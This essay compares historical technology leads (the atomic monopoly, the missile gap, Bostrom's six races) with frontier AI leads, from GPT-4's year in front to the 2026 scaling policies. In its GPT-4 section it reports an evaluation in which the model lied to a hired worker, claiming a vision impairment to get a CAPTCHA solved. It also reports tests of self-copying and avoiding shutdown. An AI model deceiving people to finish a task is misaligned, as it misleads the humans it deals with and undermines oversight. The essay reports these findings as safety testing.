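In September 1944 Bush and James Conant, another of the project's scientific leaders, advised the government that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). They were almost exactly right. Intelligence analysts made less accurate estimates after the war, which *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces through declassified reports.

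| Date of estimate | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |
| **Actual first test** | **29 August 1949** |

In July 1948 the analysts thought that the monopoly would probably last another five years, but it ended after fourteen months. A leader that had planned to use the last two years of its expected lead for safety work would have lost the lead before starting that work.

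The analysts based their 1948 estimate of the Soviet atomic project mainly on uranium supplies. The United States had secured almost all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50 percent uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 percent. Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the text of that estimate, also mentions a report that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. But the Soviet Union had found usable deposits in the Ural Mountains, of which the analysts had no direct evidence.

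The analysts did have indirect evidence of the size of the Soviet programme. In January 1947 a source inside a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal from ore. The entire United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The Bitterfeld shipments could have been enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union couldn't have enough ore for a programme of that size, and kept their old estimates.

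They also based their timetable on the American project, although a follower has advantages that the leader lacked. The Soviet Union had captured German scientists, spies inside the Manhattan Project and a detailed account that the Americans had published. It also knew that a bomb would work. Steury probably overstates the German contribution, since his claim that Heisenberg was close to building a bomb contradicts what Goudsmit found.

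The American government learned of the Soviet test from radioactivity in the air. On 9 September 1949 the director of the CIA gave Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific. Burr (2019) describes it as carefully worded and uncertain about the cause. The report's first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia.

### The offer to give up the lead

The United States came closest to using its lead for safety with its plan for international control of atomic energy. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report after the officials who led the work, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would have a worldwide monopoly over the materials, plants and processes needed to make bombs, and would also do advanced research. According to an account by Los Alamos National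 Laboratory, the report proposed this research role on the view that an agency which only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats.

The report left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Truman then asked Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch insisted that punishment for violations be "immediate and certain", and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto it. The United States and its allies could easily outvote the Soviet Union, so without a veto Stalin would have had no protection against a punishment he thought unfair.

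Five days after Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries first ban nuclear weapons and only then discuss how to make sure that everyone obeyed. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk, since the American plan let the United States keep its bombs while the controls came into force in stages, and the Soviet plan required it to give them up before any controls existed.

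According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any willingness to compromise over the next six months. The United States was rapidly demobilising its army and saw the bomb as its protection against Soviet troops in Europe. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb as fast as it could. It abstained when the plan for international control came to a vote on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

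A Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Lindsay concluded that the Soviet Union would not accept inspection even if the United States stopped making bombs. He may have been right, but this was one aide's judgement after one conversation, and the United States never tested his conclusion.

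The plan failed with about two and a half years of the monopoly left, so the negotiators had not run out of time. A longer lead would have helped only if something else had changed, such as the Soviet leadership. Stalin died in March 1953. If the Soviet bomb had arrived on the date analysts thought most probable, the United States could have tried again with his successors while it still had the only bombs, though nobody can know whether they would have been more willing than he was to agree.

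The lead may even have made agreement harder. It gave the United States something to offer, but the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own work while only the United States had bombs and experience of making them.

### More bombs, and a war that nobody started

The stockpile grew while the diplomats talked. The Department of Energy has declassified its size for each year, but Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures.

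| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The two series give different numbers but show the same trend. The rapid growth began in 1948, when American analysts thought a Soviet bomb was still years away, so fear of an imminent one does not explain it.

Very few people knew these figures at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes from a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control. McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. Voters and most of their representatives therefore could not judge how strong their country's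 position was or debate how to use it.

The US military centred its plans for war with the Soviet Union on an atomic air attack. But the historian David Holloway reports that in May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff found that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country. Four years of atomic monopoly had not given the United States a decisive strategic advantage, at least in the military's own judgement.

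Some people nevertheless wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The historian Gian Gentile found that the idea of preventive war, or attacking the Soviet Union before it became a nuclear threat, was widespread in American planning after 1945. Leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans strongly disapproved of striking first. Others were blunter. For a few years, the philosopher Bertrand Russell seems to have favoured threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said that if others wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he wanted to do it today, though he may have been trying to impress anti-communist officials.

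The United States didn't use its monopoly to attack its rivals. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that one reason was that conquering the world by nuclear war would have meant an enormous loss of lives, money and moral standing, even for the only country with the bomb. He points out that a first strike would be much more tempting to a country with a lead so large that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone. America's restraint is therefore only weak evidence about how a leader with a much greater advantage would behave.

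### The hydrogen bomb

In January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, Truman ordered work to continue on the hydrogen bomb, which gets most of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945. The United States also built more atomic bombs and had 841 weapons by 1952. Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website, links both decisions to the shock of losing the monopoly.

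The timing fits the 2013 race model, in which a leader takes more risks as its rival gets closer. But the United States had been expanding its arsenal quickly for more than a year before the test, so losing its lead sped up an expansion that had already begun.

The American lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes CIA historians as saying that the Soviet test came "a scant nine months" later, and adds that the timing shocked the United States again.

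### Six technology races

The race to build the atomic bomb is one of six technology races that Bostrom compares in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*. He picked technologies that both superpowers thought important for military or symbolic reasons, and estimated how long the second country took to match the first.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
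| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

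Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. Whether such a lag leaves one AI project with no close competitor depends on how fast AI improves once it reaches human level. If it becomes vastly superhuman within days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If that takes decades, several projects will make the transition at the same time, and none is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate.

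In between, a modest lead could become decisive because progress speeds up, so the same lead in time becomes an enormous lead in capability. Bostrom imagines an AI that needs nine months to go from human level to doing most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become a powerful superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead finishes in month 12, when its rival is only six months into the process and still three months from the point where its own progress takes off.

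The lags are approximate. The 36-month lag for the hydrogen bomb ends in 1955, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb that got most of its power from fusion. Counting from the American test to the Soviet test of 1953 gives nine months. Bostrom acknowledges that such gaps depend on what counts as an equivalent capability.

The lags also measure only the time to a first success. In 1949 the Soviet Union had tested one bomb and the United States had about 170, so the Soviet Union was still far behind. And in all six races, two governments could spend almost whatever they liked and steal from each other. Even so, only two of the lags are longer than four years, which suggests that a lead of the "many years" Bostrom wanted would be unusual.

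A lead can also stay hidden. British government cryptographers worked out two of the main methods of modern encryption in the early 1970s. Academics who didn't know of this work rediscovered the methods and published them in 1976 and 1978.

### The missile gap

In the missile race that Emery-Xu and colleagues used as an example, the United States was ahead but believed it was behind. Declassified estimates show how the mistake lasted so long.

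The fear had some basis. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, fifteen months before the United States, and launched the first satellite that October. In November a panel of experts warned the American government of a coming "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. But the Soviet Union had not deployed many missiles.

American agencies' guesses about how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build varied widely. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list the 1960 forecasts. The last row comes from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the declassified text of an estimate the intelligence agencies produced that September.

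| Estimate | Soviet missiles ready to launch in mid-1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 (as of September) | 75 to 125 |

Even the new estimate was probably too high, since the Soviet Union seems to have had only four missiles in place. The Air Force disagreed and put the Soviet force at about 50. An essay by the CIA (1975) describes the dispute as an information gap that spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed in late 1961. A group of intelligence officers had already reported in April 1960 that the Soviet Union had only one working launch site, its test range at Tyuratam, but the official figures stayed high for more than a year.

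People drew different lessons from the low number. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, thought the number demolished the idea that the Soviet Union was bent on world conquest, because the Soviets had passed up their only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States. The September estimate gives a more technical explanation, that Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 that their first missile was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers and were waiting for a better one. They already had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most within reach of Western Europe. If that explanation is right, the Soviet Union had only delayed its build-up of long-range missiles.

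Either way, the United States had spent four years rushing to catch up with a rival that was not ahead. Better information about that rival would have given it a reason to slow down, which is the second step in Bostrom's chain.

Revealing the American lead had risks too. In October 1961 the American official Roswell Gilpatric made clear in a speech that the United States knew it was ahead. Nine days later the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history. Soviet leaders must have been preparing that test before the speech, but the public humiliation may have made them more hostile in the year before the Cuban Missile Crisis.

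### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Up to 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, but the bomb belonged to the US government. Truman could decide what to do with it, and he had no American competitor to worry about. The leading AI developers are private companies with rivals in the same country, so none of them can use a national lead as Truman could have used his. Bostrom expected governments to take over any project on their territory that seemed close to superintelligence, and thought that powerful states might steal, threaten or destroy projects elsewhere.

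Copying an AI would also be easier than copying the bomb. Soviet spies obtained valuable information about the bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors and factories. Bostrom noted that an advanced AI is software, which a thief could send over a network or carry away on a memory device. The thief would need computers to run it but could skip most of the work of developing it, so a theft could end a lead of several years in a day. But Bostrom also thought that a project run largely by AI might be better at keeping secrets, since it would have fewer employees for a rival to bribe or hire.

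The largest difference from AI is the danger to the builder. The American stockpile mainly threatened other countries, and the United States wanted time to reach an agreement or strengthen its position, rather than to protect itself from its own bombs. The Manhattan Project did face one possible accident that could have killed everyone, which was a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere. Scientists could use known physics to calculate whether this would happen before they tested anything. Toby Ord (2022) describes how they managed the risk in a report on the bomb's development.

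AI developers have no comparable theory. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* argues that these developers are more likely to make a serious mistake because they understand less about their systems. If so, the leading AI developer has a reason to pause that Truman lacked, because its own system could destroy it even if no rival ever caught up.

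## GPT-4's year in front, 2022 to 2024

GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, gave the company a long lead. Unlike the US government during its atomic monopoly, OpenAI was a private company with several competitors in its own country.

The research group Epoch AI measures such leads with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and no model since has led for a third as long. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place in February 2024, based on the dates in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

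| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trains its first Claude model and doesn't release it |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and starts recruiting outside testers |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which uses a weaker model |
| December 2022 | Google holds emergency meetings about ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | Microsoft and Google announce their own chatbots in the same week |
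| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens its chatbot, Bard, to people on a waiting list |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus overtakes GPT-4 |

The index counts only the time after release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it, so Claude 3 Opus overtook it 18 months after OpenAI finished training it. The gap between the two companies was shorter than that, because Anthropic must also have had its model for some time before releasing it.

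### How far ahead GPT-4 was

GPT-4 scored in the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also compares GPT-4 with rival models on seven academic benchmarks, four of which appear below.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 | Best outside language model | Best outside system, including those tuned for the test |
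|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 86.4 | 70.7 | 75.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.0 | 26.2 | 65.8 |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 92.0 | 58.8 | 87.3 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 80.9 | 70.8 | 88.4 |

GPT-4 beat the best general-purpose rival on all seven benchmarks in OpenAI's table and lost to a specially tuned system only on DROP. The GSM-8K result overstates GPT-4's advantage, because OpenAI had included some of that benchmark's practice problems in the training data. On HumanEval, the strongest outside system was built on OpenAI's own GPT-3.5. OpenAI could compare GPT-4 only with published results, so the table doesn't show how it compared with models that other developers were keeping private.

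OpenAI kept most of its own methods private too. It left GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Withholding these details protected OpenAI's lead and also made it harder for less careful developers to build an equivalent model, so a reader can't tell which reason mattered more.

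### What OpenAI did with the months before release

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks, describes the company's six months of safety work before the launch. GPT-4 "finished training" in August 2022, but this probably refers to the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text, because OpenAI kept adjusting the model's behaviour throughout those six months.

OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and law, to look for ways GPT-4 could do harm. One of them connected the model to a literature search, a chemistry planner and a tool for checking what suppliers sell. The combined system found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, and OpenAI warned that someone could use the same approach to find alternatives to dangerous compounds.

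The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could make money, copy itself to new servers and avoid being shut down. It could not, at least in these preliminary tests. In one test, GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out of websites, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

ARC never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better than the version ARC tested. OpenAI acknowledged that both changes were relevant to the abilities ARC was testing. ARC also couldn't train the model further on the tasks, which might have revealed more. OpenAI therefore released GPT-4 before outside evaluators had tested the final version for arguably its most serious potential danger, even though no public rival was close behind.

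The rest of the work changed how the model behaved. OpenAI wrote rules for judging answers and had a copy of GPT-4 apply them, classifying each answer to a request as, for example, a proper refusal, an evasive one, harmful content or a safe reply. OpenAI used these classifications in training to reward GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. To reduce false statements, it also had GPT-4 list the unsupported claims in its own answers, rewrite the answers without them and check again.

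Both methods needed the trained model, so OpenAI couldn't have done this work much earlier. That supports the AI Futures Project's view that time late in development is especially valuable, although in Gan's model safety research is equally productive throughout. Some preparation can start sooner. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, and argues that such forecasts could improve safety decisions before training begins.

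The extra months led to measurable improvements. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Given prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, it produced such text 0.73 percent of the time, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5. On a test of common misconceptions, work to reduce false statements raised accuracy from about 30 percent in an earlier version to about 60 percent. The first two comparisons are between different models, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-4's greater ability rather than the extra time. People could still get around the safeguards with carefully worded requests.

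Some testers thought the work fell short. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* quotes ARC's judgement that its testing so far was "insufficient for many reasons". Another tester, Aviv Ovadya, concluded that "red teaming alone is not enough" (red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws).

OpenAI spent part of its lead on safety, as Bostrom hoped a leader would. But much of this work also made GPT-4 a better product, since customers prefer a chatbot that makes fewer things up and doesn't insult them. This fits Brundage's objection that safety and capability don't trade off neatly. It also makes the case a weak test of whether a leader will give up months of its lead for safety work that customers don't value.

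### Acceleration risk

OpenAI also worried about how the release would affect other developers. It used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. It gave this risk as one reason for spending six months on preparation.

To estimate the risk, OpenAI asked forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the release would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They predicted that OpenAI could reduce acceleration by waiting another six months, or by publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the forecasters expected a delay to reduce acceleration.

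OpenAI released GPT-4 in March without the further delay, and the system card doesn't explain why. It also doesn't give the date of the forecasts, so the forecasters may already have influenced how long OpenAI waited. On publicity, OpenAI wrote that it had learned from recent releases that a quiet launch doesn't help much when people can easily use the new capability. It was probably thinking of ChatGPT, which it had launched as a modest "research preview".

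With hindsight, OpenAI could have waited the extra six months and kept its lead. A release in September 2023 would still have come about five months before Claude 3 Opus, if Anthropic had kept to the same schedule. If the forecasters were right, Anthropic might have taken longer. But OpenAI couldn't have been confident of this in March 2023, when Google had just announced Bard and Anthropic had an unreleased model. The second step in Bostrom's chain, that the leader knows how much time it has, was therefore doubtful even for the company with the longest lead on the index. Waiting would also have cost OpenAI revenue.

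OpenAI separately studied how GPT-4 might affect international stability and concluded that the most likely way was by increasing demand for competing products in other countries. If so, releasing GPT-4 would give foreign developers a reason to invest in catching up.

To avoid a race, OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The promise applies only when OpenAI is behind, so it didn't require OpenAI to slow down in 2023, when it was in front.

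### How rivals responded to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on a version of GPT-3.5, on 30 November 2022. Verdict reports that it gained more than a million users within days. ChatGPT alarmed OpenAI's rivals, who had been hurrying for three months by the time OpenAI released GPT-4.

Google feared for its $149 billion search business because people might ask a chatbot instead of searching. Firstpost's *ChatGPT has forced Google to rethink its AI strategy* describes meetings that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, held in December 2022. By December 22, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022) described a massive effort to close the gap. A *New York Times* article that Deccan Herald carried in January 2023 reported that Pichai had declared a "code red", that Google's founders had returned to review its AI strategy, and that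 the company planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year.

The same article describes an internal presentation in which Google made accuracy and safety priorities for its search chatbot, but said that for other products it would try to limit hateful, dangerous and false output rather than prevent it. The *New York Times* also reported that Google had created a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Another *Times* article, reproduced by Communications Today, reports that Google's head of legal affairs told the executives who review new technology to speed up AI projects, although some of them said they would maintain safety standards.

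*In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* reports that in March 2023 two Google reviewers tried to stop the company from launching a chatbot that they believed made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google opened Bard to the public that month anyway, but with some precautions. According to Fortune (2023), it used a waiting list, limited how much people could interact with Bard and kept it on a separate site from the search engine.

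Microsoft moved faster, investing $10 billion in OpenAI in January and adding an upgraded version of ChatGPT's technology to Bing in February. Sraders (2023) wrote in *Despite a rocky start* that the contest had gone "from zero to 100 in the course of a week". According to Fortune, Microsoft's chatbot soon likened one journalist to Hitler and urged another to leave his wife. After the bad press, Microsoft limited how much people could interact with it. Ethicists and other employees had warned the company about the underlying technology many months earlier.

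Microsoft was both OpenAI's partner and its competitor for users. It released OpenAI's technology to the public with too few safeguards while OpenAI was still testing GPT-4. A leading developer's caution therefore doesn't protect people from its technology if the developer lets a less cautious company use it.

By January 2023, two smaller companies, You.com and Perplexity, were also offering search engines that answered questions through a chatbot. They added to the pressure on Google, though competing in search is different from training the most capable model.

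Google's behaviour broadly fits the 2013 race model, in which a developer that is behind reduces its precautions to catch up. But the stakes were much lower. Google listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as its main risks, and its reviewers worried about false or harmful statements. Companies may be less willing to reduce precautions if they think a mistake could kill everyone, including their own staff.

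The episode also doesn't show that a larger lead provokes more racing. Google declared its code red three months before OpenAI published GPT-4's results, in response to a popular chatbot built on a weaker model. If OpenAI had kept that chatbot private, it might have had just as large a technical lead without causing the same alarm. But a company that needs revenue can't easily keep its products private for long, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden leads can undermine cooperation in other ways.

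### The Claude that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, had faced a similar choice earlier in 2022. It trained its first version of Claude that spring and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), posted on 8 March, explains that the company didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, so it generally didn't publish capabilities research and tried to be careful about demonstrating what its best models could do. Anthropic began releasing Claude once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had shrunk.

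This wording suggests that Claude was ahead of anything the public could use in 2022. Anthropic may even have led for a few months without outsiders knowing, until OpenAI finished training GPT-4. If so, OpenAI could not have been sure it was in front when it began its months of testing.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, studies such decisions as costly signals, meaning actions or promises that a company or government would lose something by abandoning. In its brief on the subject, CSET describes Anthropic's delay as a signal whose losses fell on the company over time, and interprets it as willingness to avoid the kind of corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot. But a signal can only restrain rivals who see it and care about it, and Anthropic's post came out more than three months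 after OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the chatbot race by several months but couldn't prevent it. The leader Fudenberg and Koh describe would have raced in this situation because it would have expected its rival to keep going. Anthropic got some months of safety research on a strong model, but the post doesn't describe how much Anthropic learned that it couldn't have learned after a release.

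Anthropic did not promise in the post that it would never push the frontier forward, though some outsiders understood it that way. It argued that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, and that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead a year later.

### Whether the rivals would have come anyway

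If other companies were about to release chatbots regardless, OpenAI's decisions did less harm than the timeline suggests. There is good evidence that they had the means to do so. Google had offered its chatbot LaMDA to a small number of people, and the *New York Times* thought it could rival ChatGPT. Anthropic had Claude. Microsoft's employees were discussing a planned chatbot about six months before ChatGPT came out, though it relied on outside AI technology. *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War* points out that Amazon, Apple and Google had also been selling voice assistants for years, but technical limits and business mistakes had held those products back.

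Google has also denied rushing Bard out, in testimony at an antitrust trial by Elizabeth Reid, its vice president in charge of search. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* questions this, given the events of February 2023. Reid was defending her employer in court, and her account is hard to reconcile with the reports of a code red and faster reviews.

Google had the technology but not enough reason to release it. Yoav Barel, the founder of a chatbot conference, told Verdict that a company in Google's position had more to lose than to gain from introducing something new. Microsoft had lost earlier contests in search and mobile phones, so it needed a new market. Once ChatGPT gave people an alternative to search, Google could also lose customers by holding back.

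OpenAI therefore probably made the race start sooner and made Google less careful, even if the race would have happened anyway. Nobody can say how much sooner. Microsoft might have launched its chatbot within months and alarmed Google in the same way, or Google, without a successful competitor, might have kept LaMDA in limited testing for another year or more. Google's internal plans from before November 2022 would help narrow this down.

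It is also unclear how much the alarm sped up progress at the frontier rather than product releases. GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after Google declared its emergency, so Google's effort did not quickly erase OpenAI's lead. Google did eventually catch up. Its Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 153.4 on Epoch AI's index, against 150.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. Two weeks later, Goldman (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared his own code red and promised staff a stronger model within a week.

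## What the laboratories promised and did when ahead or level in 2026

No company in 2026 had a lead as long as the one OpenAI had with GPT-4. The top American developers were weeks or a few months apart, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had written down how they would behave in a close race. During the year, both companies paused some of their training and held back finished models. Their rules and pauses are some of the best evidence on whether companies will slow down for safety, and whether they need a long lead to do it.

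### OpenAI's rules about its rivals

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise applies when another developer is ahead, so it did not bind OpenAI while GPT-4 was in front. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later listed this clause and a cap on shareholders' returns among the ways the company had tried to give itself good incentives.

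A promise like this would be very valuable in the 2013 race model, because a leader that no longer feared undercutting could take full precautions with even a tiny lead. But every rival close enough to win would have to make the same promise. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether another project was close to success, shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously. The Charter committed OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", so the company was trying to avoid the situation in which the promise would apply.

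OpenAI seems to have dropped the promise. Its new principles, published in April 2026, leave it out, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. That month Sam Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Under the Charter, OpenAI would have helped one careful project finish first, which would have given that project the power Altman wanted nobody to have.

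OpenAI's other rule is about careless rivals. It is part of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for preventing severe harm from its models. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, the company wrote that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI set itself four conditions:

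1. It would rigorously confirm that the risks had really changed.
2. It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the update objected to this clause in particular.

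A company several years ahead would have little use for the clause, because no rival would have an equally dangerous system to release, but one seven weeks ahead might be able to use it within two months. The fourth condition still lets the least careful developer lower OpenAI's standards, since OpenAI could drop some safeguards whenever that developer did and remain the safer of the two. The third condition is stricter, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met that condition.

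### Anthropic's duty to delay

Anthropic has gone furthest in making its duties depend on its lead. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy did not mention a lead as a condition. Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes this as a commitment to pause.

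Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version commits the company to delaying development and deployment as needed if it has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

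A separate commitment applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then be at least as safe as they are, and delay if necessary. Together the two commitments leave a gap:

| Anthropic's position | Its competitors' safety | Is Anthropic committed to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly ahead | Any | Yes, until its safety case is strong or its lead is gone |
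| Level, behind or unsure | Strong at every relevant competitor | Yes, until it is at least as safe as they are |
| Level, behind or unsure | Weak or unknown at one or more | No |

The last row describes a close race against a careless rival, the situation that worried Bostrom most. The duty to delay is also harder to start than to end, because Anthropic needs clear evidence of a lead before it must delay but can stop delaying once it no longer believes the lead is significant. Clear evidence will be rare, since competitors keep their best models private for months. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often not know enough to tell whether one of these situations applies.

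The "highly capable" condition is also demanding. Anthropic ties it to the point at which a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In version 3.4 (July 2026), Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross this threshold if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown from other causes. It may be hard to tell when a model has crossed it. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below an earlier version of the threshold, but said it was becoming harder to be confident about this.

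Anthropic's reason for the change resembles the economic models. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, and that if one pauses while others carry on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

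The argument is a convincing reason not to expect much from a pause by one company, but it is less convincing as a claim that such a pause would make the world less safe. In Gan's model, restraint by one company still brings some benefit, though less than a third of what restraint by everyone would bring. Anthropic's conclusion also depends on the company doing a lot of good by being near the front, which its critics dispute.

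Those critics mostly saw the new version as a broken promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post published on the day of the release by someone who had pushed for the change, replies that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter argues that it would have been strange for the company to promise a delay while silently meaning to delay only if others did.

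In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of the policy that it can still pause when the policy doesn't require it. By July, the policy stated that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. This leaves the decision to its managers, who have to weigh a pause against the company's revenue.

### How long a lead lasts

Anthropic's duty applies only if a company has a significant lead, and public measurements suggest that few now do. The Decoder reports Epoch AI's finding that, after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the top place on Epoch's Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times by June 2026. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, and the longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months.

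In some of these changes, a company's new model overtook its previous one. According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, the lead has passed from one laboratory to another only 12 times since GPT-4's release. If that count runs to late 2026, companies have held the lead for an average of nearly three months at a time, still much less than the year GPT-4 held it.

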